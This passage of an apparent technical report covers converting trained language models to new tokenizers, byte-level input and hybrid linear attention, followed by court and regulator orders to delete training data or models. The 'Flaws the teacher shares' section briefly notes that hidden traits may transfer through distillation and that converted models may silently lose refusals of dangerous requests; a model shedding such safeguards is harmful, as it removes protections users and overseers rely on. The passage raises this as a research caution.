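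Another three and a half hours of next-token training made almost no difference, so the choice of training signal mattered more than the length of training. The averages don't show that the converted model did much worse than the original at translating long documents from English into Ukrainian (8.7 against 14.4), though it did slightly better in the other direction (27.9 against 26.3). It may have learned to process the new tokens as input but not yet to choose among them reliably as output. On another test of translation into Ukrainian, it scored higher than the original, but both models scored under 5.

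Smaller models recovered less. Averaged over Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, Gemma 3 4B kept 95% of its multiple-choice score but only 57% of its generation score. A converted model is also limited by what its teacher knows, because a better Swahili tokenizer encodes text in fewer tokens but doesn't teach the model the language. Qwen 3 4B answered 45% of Swahili reading questions correctly with its own tokenizer and 42% with the new one, where guessing gets 25%.

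Developers who want a model to learn more of a language can continue pretraining after swapping the tokenizer. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) did this for Portuguese in *Tucano 2 Cool*, and their models of 0.5 to 3.7 billion weights lead on several Portuguese benchmarks. The project also built large new Portuguese datasets, so it is unclear from these results how much the new tokenizer contributed.

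### Bolmo: from tokens to bytes

Even with a good tokenizer, a model that receives " great" as a single number has no direct access to its letters. A byte-level model receives each letter separately, but it has to process several times as many units, and its outputs no longer align with those of a token-based teacher.

That mismatch makes distillation difficult, because a teacher with 50,000 tokens and a student with 32,000 produce lists of probabilities that can't be compared entry by entry. In principle, both lists can be converted into probabilities for the next byte. At the start of a new token, for instance, the probability that the next byte is "g" is the total probability of all tokens that begin with "g". In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave student models a temporary byte-level output for this purpose. With models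 of 1 to 8 billion weights, their method did about as well as more complicated ones, but no method improved every benchmark, and the researchers still consider the problem open.

Bolmo, the byte-level version of Olmo 3 7B, avoids the mismatch by first imitating the old tokenizer. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches about as long as the old tokens. Olmo's original layers process one vector per patch, and another small network turns the results back into bytes.

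Bolmo has to learn where each patch ends, which is difficult because a tokenizer's boundaries depend on later text. The tokenizer may treat "Wor" as a token in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", although the text up to that point is the same. Earlier byte-level models of this kind had to place boundaries using only the text so far. Minixhofer and colleagues let Bolmo use one more byte, and it soon matched the tokenizer's boundaries more than 99% of the time. When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so with each byte it also predicts whether the patch ends there.

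Training has two stages. In the first, the old layers stay frozen while the new parts learn to reproduce the original model's token boundaries, its internal vectors after four layers and its probabilities. Because patches now match tokens, the probabilities can be compared exactly. For a token "great", training pushes the product of the byte probabilities towards the teacher's probability for the whole token:

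$$P(\text{g}) \times P(\text{r} \mid \text{g}) \times \dots \times P(\text{t, end of patch} \mid \text{grea}) \approx P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{great})$$

The second stage trains all the weights on ordinary text so that the model can learn to use the letters it now receives as input.

The 39.3 billion tokens given earlier for Bolmo cover only the second stage. The first stage used another 9.8 billion, which is why *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 49 billion. That is only 0.8% of the 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. An earlier byte-level conversion of Llama 3.1 8B used 220 billion tokens.

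| Average score | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Questions without answer choices | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Some of the gain in spelling came from 75 million tokens of spelling exercises in the training data. But Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo after training on the same data for as long, so reading bytes helped too. On the HumanEval programming exercises, Bolmo solved more problems than Olmo 3 with 16 tries at each (74.7% against 71.1%) but fewer with a single try (40.6% against 49.0%). Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's remaining losses to the extra training rather than to the switch to bytes.

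Bolmo can also reuse post-training done on the original model. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions, calculated how its layers differed from the base model's, and added that difference to Bolmo:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Bolmo}} + (\theta_{\text{post-trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

With no further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the 66.9% of the post-trained Olmo. So a developer who changes the tokenizer may not have to repeat all of the post-training. This doesn't work for every model, because Bolmo's new input and output parts match the base model, and post-training sometimes changes the layers between them in ways that no longer fit those parts.

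### One byte, one token

Bolmo uses patches to reduce the number of steps through its large layers. Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B, a far larger model, without patches, so every byte is a token and passes through all 64 layers.

Qwen's vocabulary already contained a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, because byte-pair encoding starts from single bytes. The researchers kept the weights for those tokens and some special symbols, and deleted the weights for all other tokens. This cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and the language model from 26.9 to 24.4 billion weights. They left the rest of the model unchanged and needed no new embeddings.

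At first the model could barely read Chinese, in which most characters take three bytes. The original tokenizer had represented nearly every character as its own token or as part of a longer one, so the model had almost never seen characters as bytes. Training began with dictionaries of characters and words, mixed with general conversations, and continued with encyclopaedia articles. English recovered within the first 100 steps, but Chinese took the whole run. After the dictionary stage, the model could explain technical terms in English but could not give the Chinese for any of 12 English terms. It got all 12 right after 3,000 steps of the next stage, so it had kept the knowledge and only lost the connection to written Chinese.

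The original model wrote all the conversations and dictionary entries used for training. In earlier trials, a model lost nothing when trained on its own current outputs, but lost 5 to 14 points when trained on text from other sources, however good the text was.

Training took about 1,430 processor-hours on Nvidia H200s. That would cost roughly $2,100 to $4,300 at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour assumed earlier for H100-class processors, though H200s may cost more. Generating the training text took at least another 760 hours. By the $6ND$ rule, the training used about $10^{21}$ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as Bolmo. It needed far less text than Bolmo did, but each byte passes through a model more than three times the size.

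The converted model can reason step by step before answering, like the original, or answer directly. The table gives its scores for direct answers.

| Test | Original | One byte per token |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval, strict scoring) | 81.9 | 76.2 |
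| English spelling and word tasks (CUTE) | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Chinese character and word tasks (EXECUTE) | 81.6 | 93.9 |

The differences in mathematics and programming could be due to chance. When the models reasoned first, they followed instructions about equally well, but the converted model lost 4.0 points on school mathematics and 4.5 on the Chinese exams. Reasoning nearly closed the gap in English spelling (89.4% for the original, 91.2% for the converted model) because it let the original break words apart. So the conversion mostly lets the model do faster what the original could already do by reasoning first.

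The converted model also lost some knowledge about Chinese characters. The original model correctly identified which of four characters sounded the same as another 96.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the converted model. The converted model was worse at counting the strokes in a character, too. Step-by-step reasoning didn't close these gaps, because a model can't work out a character's pronunciation from its bytes.

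The losses were larger in other languages. In a small test of 22 languages without step-by-step reasoning, the original model wrote usable answers in 21 and the converted model in 11. The converted model could still copy a sentence in every language, but when asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the conversion data, which contained only Chinese and English, rather than to the change to bytes. If they are right, including more languages would prevent the damage, but nobody has tested this.

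The conversion makes the model permanently slower. Each step takes as long as before but produces one byte instead of a whole token, so the model writes Chinese and English at less than a quarter of the original's speed. For a Chinese text of 65,536 bytes, the wait before the first output grew from 4.5 seconds to almost 30. An extra component that predicts several bytes ahead might bring the speed for a single user back to 70% or 80% of the original's. Bolmo can instead gain speed by using longer patches, and it becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch.

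### Full, linear and hybrid attention

Nearly all the attention conversions so far aim to make long texts cheaper. In full attention, where each position can draw on every earlier one, the store of keys and values grows with the text, and the work of reading grows with the square of its length. Linear attention replaces that growing store with a grid of numbers, $S$, whose size never changes. In its simplest form, each token adds to the grid, and a query reads from it:

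$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_tk_t^{\top} \qquad\qquad o_t = S_tq_t$$

With linear attention, computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a head with vectors of length 128, linear attention stores a fixed grid of 16,384 numbers, as many as full attention stores for 64 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, it uses 1/500 as much memory as full attention.

The model pays for this in precision. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them retrieves exactly the value stored with it. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such directions. In a longer text the keys overlap, and the query gets back a blend of several values. A more refined version called Gated DeltaNet reduces the problem by clearing space before it writes:

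$$S_t = \alpha_tS_{t-1}(I - \beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}) + \beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly old content fades, and $\beta_t$ controls how completely the new value replaces the one already stored under that key.

Hybrid models such as Qwen3.8-27B keep full attention in some layers, for exact retrieval, and use linear attention in the rest.

### Early conversions of attention

One of the first widely known conversions made a milder change, to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In 2023, Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google averaged the key matrices within each group of heads, did the same for the value matrices, and continued pretraining for 5% of the original run. The resulting models were nearly as good as the originals and generated text much faster. But 5% is a lot by today's standards, amounting to 300 billion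 tokens for a model trained on 6 trillion.

Later methods replaced full attention with linear attention using much less training. Their results looked good on short tests, but some were misleading. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) examined LoLCATs, a method that combines linear attention with a sliding window inside each layer. They used it to convert Mistral 7B with a 64-token window, then switched off one part at a time.

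| Mistral 7B | Average on six short tests |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 |
| Converted, both parts active | 65.5 |
| Converted, sliding window only | 65.6 |
| Converted, linear attention only | 34.8 |
| Converted, no attention at all | 34.4 |

The linear part contributed nothing. The model had learned to rely on its window, which was enough for short questions about common sense and general knowledge. Benfeghoul and colleagues found the same in a model that LoLCATs' developers had released, and got converted models to use both parts through methods such as randomly switching off the window during training.

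Longer tests exposed weaknesses in several other methods. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, tested published conversions by hiding facts in documents of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asking the models to retrieve them. The best earlier model, Zebra-Llama-8B, found 68% of the facts, while the Llama model it was converted from found almost 100%. HypeNet-5B, converted from Qwen3-4B, found 58%. Llamba-3B, which keeps no full attention, found under 1%. In mathematics, where a model has to keep track of its own long working, HypeNet-5B averaged 6.4%, compared with 58.5% for Qwen3-4B.

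### Learning from its own mistakes

Raje and colleagues trace these failures to how the models were trained. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's prediction at each position in a text that the student didn't write. When it later generates its own text, it makes small errors, which go into both the text and the fixed-size grid and affect everything that follows. Because its training didn't include recovering from its own errors, it may drift into repetition or nonsense.

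Their method, On-Policy Attention Linearization (OPAL), therefore adds a long stage in which the student writes and the teacher corrects. They applied it to Qwen3-4B and to MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. Both have 36 layers. Every fourth layer kept full attention, and the other 27 switched to Gated DeltaNet, with the old attention matrices as a starting point where they fitted. The rest of the model stayed the same. Training then went through these steps:

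1. Each new layer learned by itself to reproduce the internal vectors of the layer it replaced, using 100 million tokens. All the other weights stayed frozen. At the end, the model wrote coherent text that had little to do with the question.
2. The whole model learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on existing text, first on 600 million tokens in passages of about 4,000, then on 300 million in passages of about 32,000.
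3. The model wrote 2 billion tokens of its own, and the teacher scored every one.

In the last step, the model minimised

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's own text and $H$ is its length. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. The student's texts were at first only 512 tokens long. Whenever progress stalled, the limit doubled, up to about 32,000. The mathematics problems also got harder along the way.

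The whole procedure used 3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 6-trillion-token pretraining run. That percentage somewhat understates the computation, because the student has to generate most of the text and the teacher also has to process it.

| Score (%) | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, average | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Retrieval among similar facts, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 83.8 |
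| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |

On average, retrieval recovered fully, and mathematics recovered to 83% of the original score for Qwen and 93% for MiMo. On short questions about common sense and general knowledge, Qwen kept 87% of its score and MiMo kept 94%. In exchange, the models need about a quarter as much memory as before for a text of 128,000 tokens and can serve about twice as much text per second when many people use them at once.

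The retrieval result is less impressive than it looks because training included artificial retrieval exercises similar to the test. That would explain how the converted MiMo beat its teacher at finding several facts at once in a long document (100% against 76.2%) while doing worse at picking out one fact among similar ones. The more varied long-text tests that Bertsch and colleagues used would be a better check on whether the ability has really returned.

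The converted models recovered the least performance on hard mathematics. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, they reached 63% and 70% of the original scores. These figures are noisy, as the same paper reports 40.4% for the converted Qwen in one comparison and 35.0% in another. AIME scores were still rising when training stopped, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

A controlled comparison supports the explanation about errors. Raje and colleagues trained the same half-converted Qwen model for another 400 million tokens on each of three kinds of text. It solved 33.3% of the AIME 2024 problems after training on text it had generated itself, 17.5% after training on the teacher's text and 17.1% after training on existing text. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's own outputs were the safest training data, although they were changing a tokenizer.

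Some replacements fail with this little training. The researchers gave 27 layers of each model a plain sliding window of 256 tokens, with no further training, and retrieval at 32,000 tokens fell to about zero. They then tried to switch MiMo to a compressed form of attention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses. After 3 billion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 27% of the MATH-500 problems, down from 97%.

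### Choosing which layers to convert

OPAL simply keeps every fourth layer, but some layers do more of the retrieval than others. There are about 94 million ways to choose 9 layers out of 36, far too many to test. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, therefore give every layer both kinds of attention and a dial between them:

$$H_{\text{mix}} = \alpha H_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)H_{\text{linear}}$$

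The method freezes the model's weights and adjusts the $\alpha$ values of all layers together on retrieval exercises. A small penalty on $\alpha$ pushes each layer towards linear attention unless that changes the model's answers. The layers with the highest $\alpha$ keep full attention. This selection used 20 million tokens, compared with 20 to 50 billion for two earlier methods.

However, the final model has no dials, and its weights change in later training, so a layer that looked essential at this stage may not be essential in the final model. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, instead try out actual hybrids and train their weights while choosing the layers. This raised scores by another 2.4 points on a long-text benchmark. Selecting the layers took between 0.7 and 3.6 processor-hours for models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights, but they compared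 quality only on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

Better layer selection may therefore improve on OPAL's results with almost no extra compute. But nobody seems to have combined the two methods yet, and on-policy training may already make up for a poor choice of layers.

### The main conversions compared

| Choice changed | Method | Training used | What the model recovered or gained | What it lost |
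|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer extended for Ukrainian (Gemma 3 12B) | Attention matching, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl | 240 million tokens, 7 hours | 99% of multiple-choice and 93% of generation scores | Quality of long translations into Ukrainian |
| Tokens to byte patches (Olmo 3 7B) | Two-stage distillation and training, Minixhofer and colleagues | 49.1 billion tokens | Most scores within 2 points, much better spelling | 6 points in mathematics |
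| Tokens to single bytes (Qwen3.8-27B) | Deleting vocabulary, then training mostly on encyclopaedia text and the model's own outputs, Zhang and colleagues | 7.1 billion bytes, 1,430 processor-hours | Most mathematics and code, better spelling | 4 to 6 points on some tests, three quarters of its speed, many languages |
| Separate to shared keys and values | Averaging heads, Ainslie and colleagues | 5% of pretraining | Nearly all quality, faster writing | A little quality |
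| Full to hybrid attention (Qwen3-4B, MiMo-7B) | OPAL, Raje and colleagues | 3 billion tokens | Average retrieval, 83% to 93% of mathematics | About a third of the score on the hardest mathematics |

The amounts of training are not directly comparable, because the models differ in size and some methods train only a few weights. But even the largest amount is a small fraction of pretraining, and it is well below the compute threshold at which EU rules treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

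### Flaws the teacher shares

Bolmo and the converted Qwen spell better than the models they came from, so converting a model to bytes can improve it. The attention conversions make a good model more efficient to run, but they don't show that a bad design can be repaired. In OPAL, the teacher can already find facts in long documents, and the student copies that ability. A developer whose model handles long texts badly because of its sliding windows or query-key normalisation has no such teacher. None of these experiments removed the harmful component from such a model. The long-text deficits that Bertsch and colleagues measured may therefore be harder to repair than OPAL's success suggests.

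A converted model also inherits the teacher's factual errors and its biases for or against groups of people, because distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. Hidden traits may also transfer, as in subliminal learning, because the student starts with most of the teacher's weights. Conversion is therefore a poor way to remove the effects of bad training data.

A conversion can also lose behaviour that nobody checks. The main comparisons in these papers cover knowledge, mathematics, code, spelling, retrieval and instruction following, but not whether the new model still refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to trick it. The Qwen conversion made the model worse at languages missing from the conversion's training data, and refusals could similarly disappear if the data contains few requests that the teacher would refuse. The converted Qwen also didn't follow a style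 guide in its standing instructions, which is a mild warning because developers often put safety rules there too.

The evidence is also limited to smaller models. Most have between 0.6 and 12 billion weights, and the largest has 27 billion. Gemma 3 12B was easier to convert than the 4-billion-weight version, so larger models may be easier to convert. But the leading companies' models also do work that takes hours and fills very long contexts, and OPAL's weakest results were on the tests that demand the most reasoning. No leading company has published results from converting one of its largest models this way.

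## Court and regulator orders to delete data or models

Developers can usually decide for themselves whether to fix a training choice, but if the choice broke the law, a court or regulator may order them to delete the data, the model or both. The models that companies have destroyed under such orders were small. Recent cases about large models have led to bans, payments and appeals, and judges disagree about whether a model contains its training data.

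### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, used to let companies keep algorithms they had built with data they should not have had. It let Google and YouTube keep theirs when it penalised them for violating children's privacy rules, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* (2021). An early exception came in 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the algorithms it had derived from that data, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out.

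The order against Everalbum set the pattern for later ones. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it agreed to delete the photos and the lists of numbers it had calculated from people's faces. It also had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data within 90 days. Mintz's *Algorithmic disgorgement* (2024) reports that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022, though the evidence is the company's own report to the FTC.

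Similar terms soon appeared in cases that had little to do with AI. In 2022 WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) says the algorithms were not the real issue and suggests that model deletion might become a standard penalty. In 2023 the FTC required an education technology company and Amazon's camera subsidiary Ring to delete models too, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes.

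In December 2023 the FTC applied the remedy to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC objected mainly to how the company had used the system, rather than to how it had been trained. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* therefore distinguishes deletion orders based on the data from those based on the system's use. A 2024 order against the antivirus company Avast was again based on the data, and covered algorithms derived from customers' browsing records.

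None of these cases involved a leading language model. Face recognition networks of that period typically had tens of millions of weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many. A commentary on LexBlog put the lost computing costs at up to millions of dollars and suggested that a large company could rebuild such a model in days or weeks. Today the largest training runs take months and may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also settled, so no judge had to rule on whether destroying the model was a fair penalty.

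The Everalbum wording would also be hard to apply to a language model. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 6 trillion tokens. If a single private letter of 1,000 tokens were included unlawfully, it would make up one six-billionth of the text, but the developer would still have built the whole model "in part" using it. Read literally, the wording would require the deletion of nearly every large model trained on web pages, because some of those pages contain data that somebody posted illegally.

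### When a model counts as personal data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation has processed it unlawfully. The organisation can delete a record from a database, but applying the right to a model's weights first requires deciding whether they contain personal data.

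The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, addressed this at Ireland's request in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

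- The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant.
- The chance of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge each model separately, partly from the developer's documentation. Some models fail the conditions because of what they are designed to do, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

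Developers who rely on unlearning could fail this test, because a little further training often restores the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. If that training costs a few dollars and the weights are public, an authority could reasonably conclude that the model still contains the data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. The paper argued that a language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words, contains no records about particular people, and calculates an answer such as somebody's birthday when asked. On this view, people could demand corrections to what a chatbot tells others about them but would have no claim over the weights, and unlawful training would not by itself make the finished model unlawful to use.

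The Board answers that data can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This seems the better argument where a model reliably reproduces a private fact from its training data. It is weaker where the model only infers a likely fact, since inferring a stranger's likely nationality from their surname requires no stored information about them. The Board's case-by-case test does at least allow for this difference.

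If a developer has broken the rules, the Opinion leaves the national authority to choose a proportionate response. The authority can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, it may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both. It should weigh the risk to the people concerned, how serious the violation was, how much personal data is involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider what the developer can do to remedy the violation, and the Board gives retraining as an example.

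The consequences also depend on who uses the model and whether it still holds personal data. If the original developer keeps using a model that holds personal data, the unlawful training can make that use unlawful too. Another company that uses the model should have checked where its data came from, especially if a court or authority had already found a violation. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the Board thinks the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation should not affect its use.

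The European approach differs from the FTC's on that last point. Everalbum had to delete its models because of how they were developed, whether or not anyone could recover a customer's face from the weights. Under the Opinion, a developer who trained a model unlawfully could still be fined, but might keep the model by removing the personal data afterwards.

European courts have not yet settled what should happen to a large model trained in breach of the GDPR. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts, because it considered the training lawful.

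### Song lyrics in the weights

A court has answered a similar question in copyright law. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known lyrics. Its lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT short questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of several songs, with some errors. GEMA won its main claims in November 2025 (Munich Regional Court I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*).

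OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in the training data. The judges compared them with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the models must have memorised them, because the matches were too long and complex to be chance. EU law protects authors against copying in any form, and the judges saw no reason to treat weights differently from other formats. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards some of the original recording, and some JPEG images scatter their information through the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show which weights held which song.

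OpenAI argued that users can lead a chatbot to produce almost any text. To show this, its lawyers wrote a 13-part riddle, with questions such as six times six, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this supported GEMA, because the riddle contained clues to every word, while GEMA's lawyers had given the chatbot little more than a title.

German law also has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The judges accepted that this exception covers the copies a developer makes while preparing a training set, but held that it does not extend to copies that remain in the model, because those are not needed for the analysis.

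The court forbade OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its language models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or in the chatbot's answers. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. The court did not order the company to destroy anything. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4 from the German chatbot in April 2025 and introduced GPT-5 in August. The case did not cover whether GPT-5 had memorised the same songs.

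OpenAI appealed. It maintains that the court misunderstood the technology, since OpenAI's models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* similarly objects that the court treated an accidental side effect of training as copying and so undermined the exception for data mining. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

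By then the same court had gone further, ruling in July 2026 against Suno, an American company whose model generates music (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). GEMA's staff and lawyers had prompted the model with the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "70s, Disco", but nothing about the melody. They ran the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, then selected the clearest matches. This procedure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get a copy, but it is better evidence that the tune is in the weights, because a few hundred attempts would not produce a long, recognisable melody by luck.

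The court banned Suno from storing the songs in Germany in the weights of two model versions. An outside provider kept copies of the model there on servers close to users. The judges also held that offering the model to the German public infringes copyright, according to the court's press release in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*. Moving the servers abroad would therefore not end the infringement. This judgment was not final either.

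### Getty Images and Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

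Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs, but argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying them. The judge disagreed. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy, but only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the facts were different. In the Munich case, the chatbot had reproduced nine lyrics recognisably, though with errors, while both sides in the London case agreed that the model held no copies. A rough calculation shows how the rulings can both be right. By the estimate used earlier for LoRA, a network can store about 2 bits per weight. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights and learned from roughly two billion images, so it could store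 only about one bit per image, far too little to hold them all. A lyric of 400 tokens might need only about 400 bits, and GPT-3 had room for 350 billion bits.

A model can't store its whole training set, but it can easily store a few works, including pictures, that are repeated many times in it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, mostly of pictures that occurred many times in the data. If Getty had shown that near-copies of its own photographs could be recovered, its London case might have gone differently.

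### What the Anthropic settlement required

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit by a group of authors against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a judge in California ruled that training on books was fair use, meaning US law allowed it without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

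Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them. It did not have to delete or retrain any model, because the judge had objected to the library and not to the training. Anything its models had learned from the books stayed in their weights.

The Munich judges discussed this ruling in the Suno case because they also had to apply US law to Suno's training in America. They found that the training was not fair use. They reasoned that the training text in the California cases had not substantially reached users, whereas Suno's model produced music for users that was much like the originals. If American courts adopt that distinction, a developer's legal position will depend partly on how much its model memorises, which nobody knows for certain until after training.

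### Whether deletion is disproportionate

OpenAI told the Munich court that a ban might force it to close ChatGPT in Germany over a trivial part of its use. It asked for at least six months to adapt, but the court refused. The judges reasoned that any injunction causes hardship, that users could turn to other companies' models and that OpenAI could buy a licence. OpenAI had also known about the claim since GEMA's warning letter of November 2024, a year earlier. OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months, so it could have trained one in the meantime.

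German law sometimes lets an infringer pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, but only if the infringement was neither intentional nor negligent. The judges also refused OpenAI this option. Researchers had published evidence in 2021 that GPT-2 had memorised training text, and OpenAI had helped them confirm it, so the company knew about the risk before it released the models in the case.

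There is still a good argument that deletion can be out of proportion to the harm. Destroying GPT-4o because of nine songs would also destroy what it had learned from everything else, and would take a tool away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. If a filter can prevent nearly all the harm, deletion may add very little benefit. Deletion also achieves little for an open-weight model, because other people keep their copies.

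The argument for deleting even expensive models is that sparing them would reward the violation. A developer would be safest if it trained the largest possible model before anyone could object, because the cost of undoing the training would protect it. Only small companies with cheap models would lose them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum should forfeit "the fruits of its deception". World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* similarly argues that a company allowed to keep its model keeps the gains from acting improperly.

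These arguments partly concern different aims. If the aim is to take away the profit, a large enough payment works as well as deletion and wastes less. If the earlier rough estimate is right, Anthropic's settlement was probably more than it spent on final training runs in the first half of 2026, so paying is not always the lenient option. But if a model reveals somebody's medical history, a payment to the state doesn't stop it, and the case for changing or withdrawing the model is much stronger.

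Retraining a model outside the normal schedule is very expensive. Leaving the data out of the next model costs little beyond the filtering, because the developer was going to train that model anyway. A court or regulator could therefore require the developer to remove the data from its next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. This would keep most of the deterrent effect for much less money, although the people affected would have to wait.

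### Alternatives to deleting the model

| Response | What it can achieve | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Stops most users from seeing the material | The material in the weights |
| Payment or licence | Compensates the owner, and a licence can make further use lawful | The material in the weights |
| Unlearning | Makes the material harder to get out | Often traces that further training can restore |
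| Correction in the next model | Produces a model that never trained on the material | The old model until the developer withdraws it |
| Deletion of the model | Ends the developer's own use of it | Copies that other people hold |

Filters are the quickest to introduce. The EDPB lists them among the measures that can reduce privacy risks. It also suggests letting people report when a model repeats their data, so that the developer can investigate and try to make the model unlearn it. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* includes filters among the practical ways to respond to that judgment, along with licences and retraining for future versions. On the court's reasoning, however, a filter can satisfy only half the order, because it stops the chatbot from displaying the lyrics but leaves the unlawful copy in the weights.

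A licence solves that problem for songs, because the owner can permit the copy, and one deal with GEMA can cover thousands of songwriters. Licensing works less well for privacy, because no comparable body can consent on behalf of everyone whose name appears on a web page.

Reliable unlearning would be the obvious remedy, because a court could order a developer to remove nine songs and leave the rest of the model alone. But Lizzo and Heck list formal guarantees of forgetting among the field's open problems, so a developer can't yet prove to a judge that a song is gone. It can show only that its tests failed to recover the song, which might be enough for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

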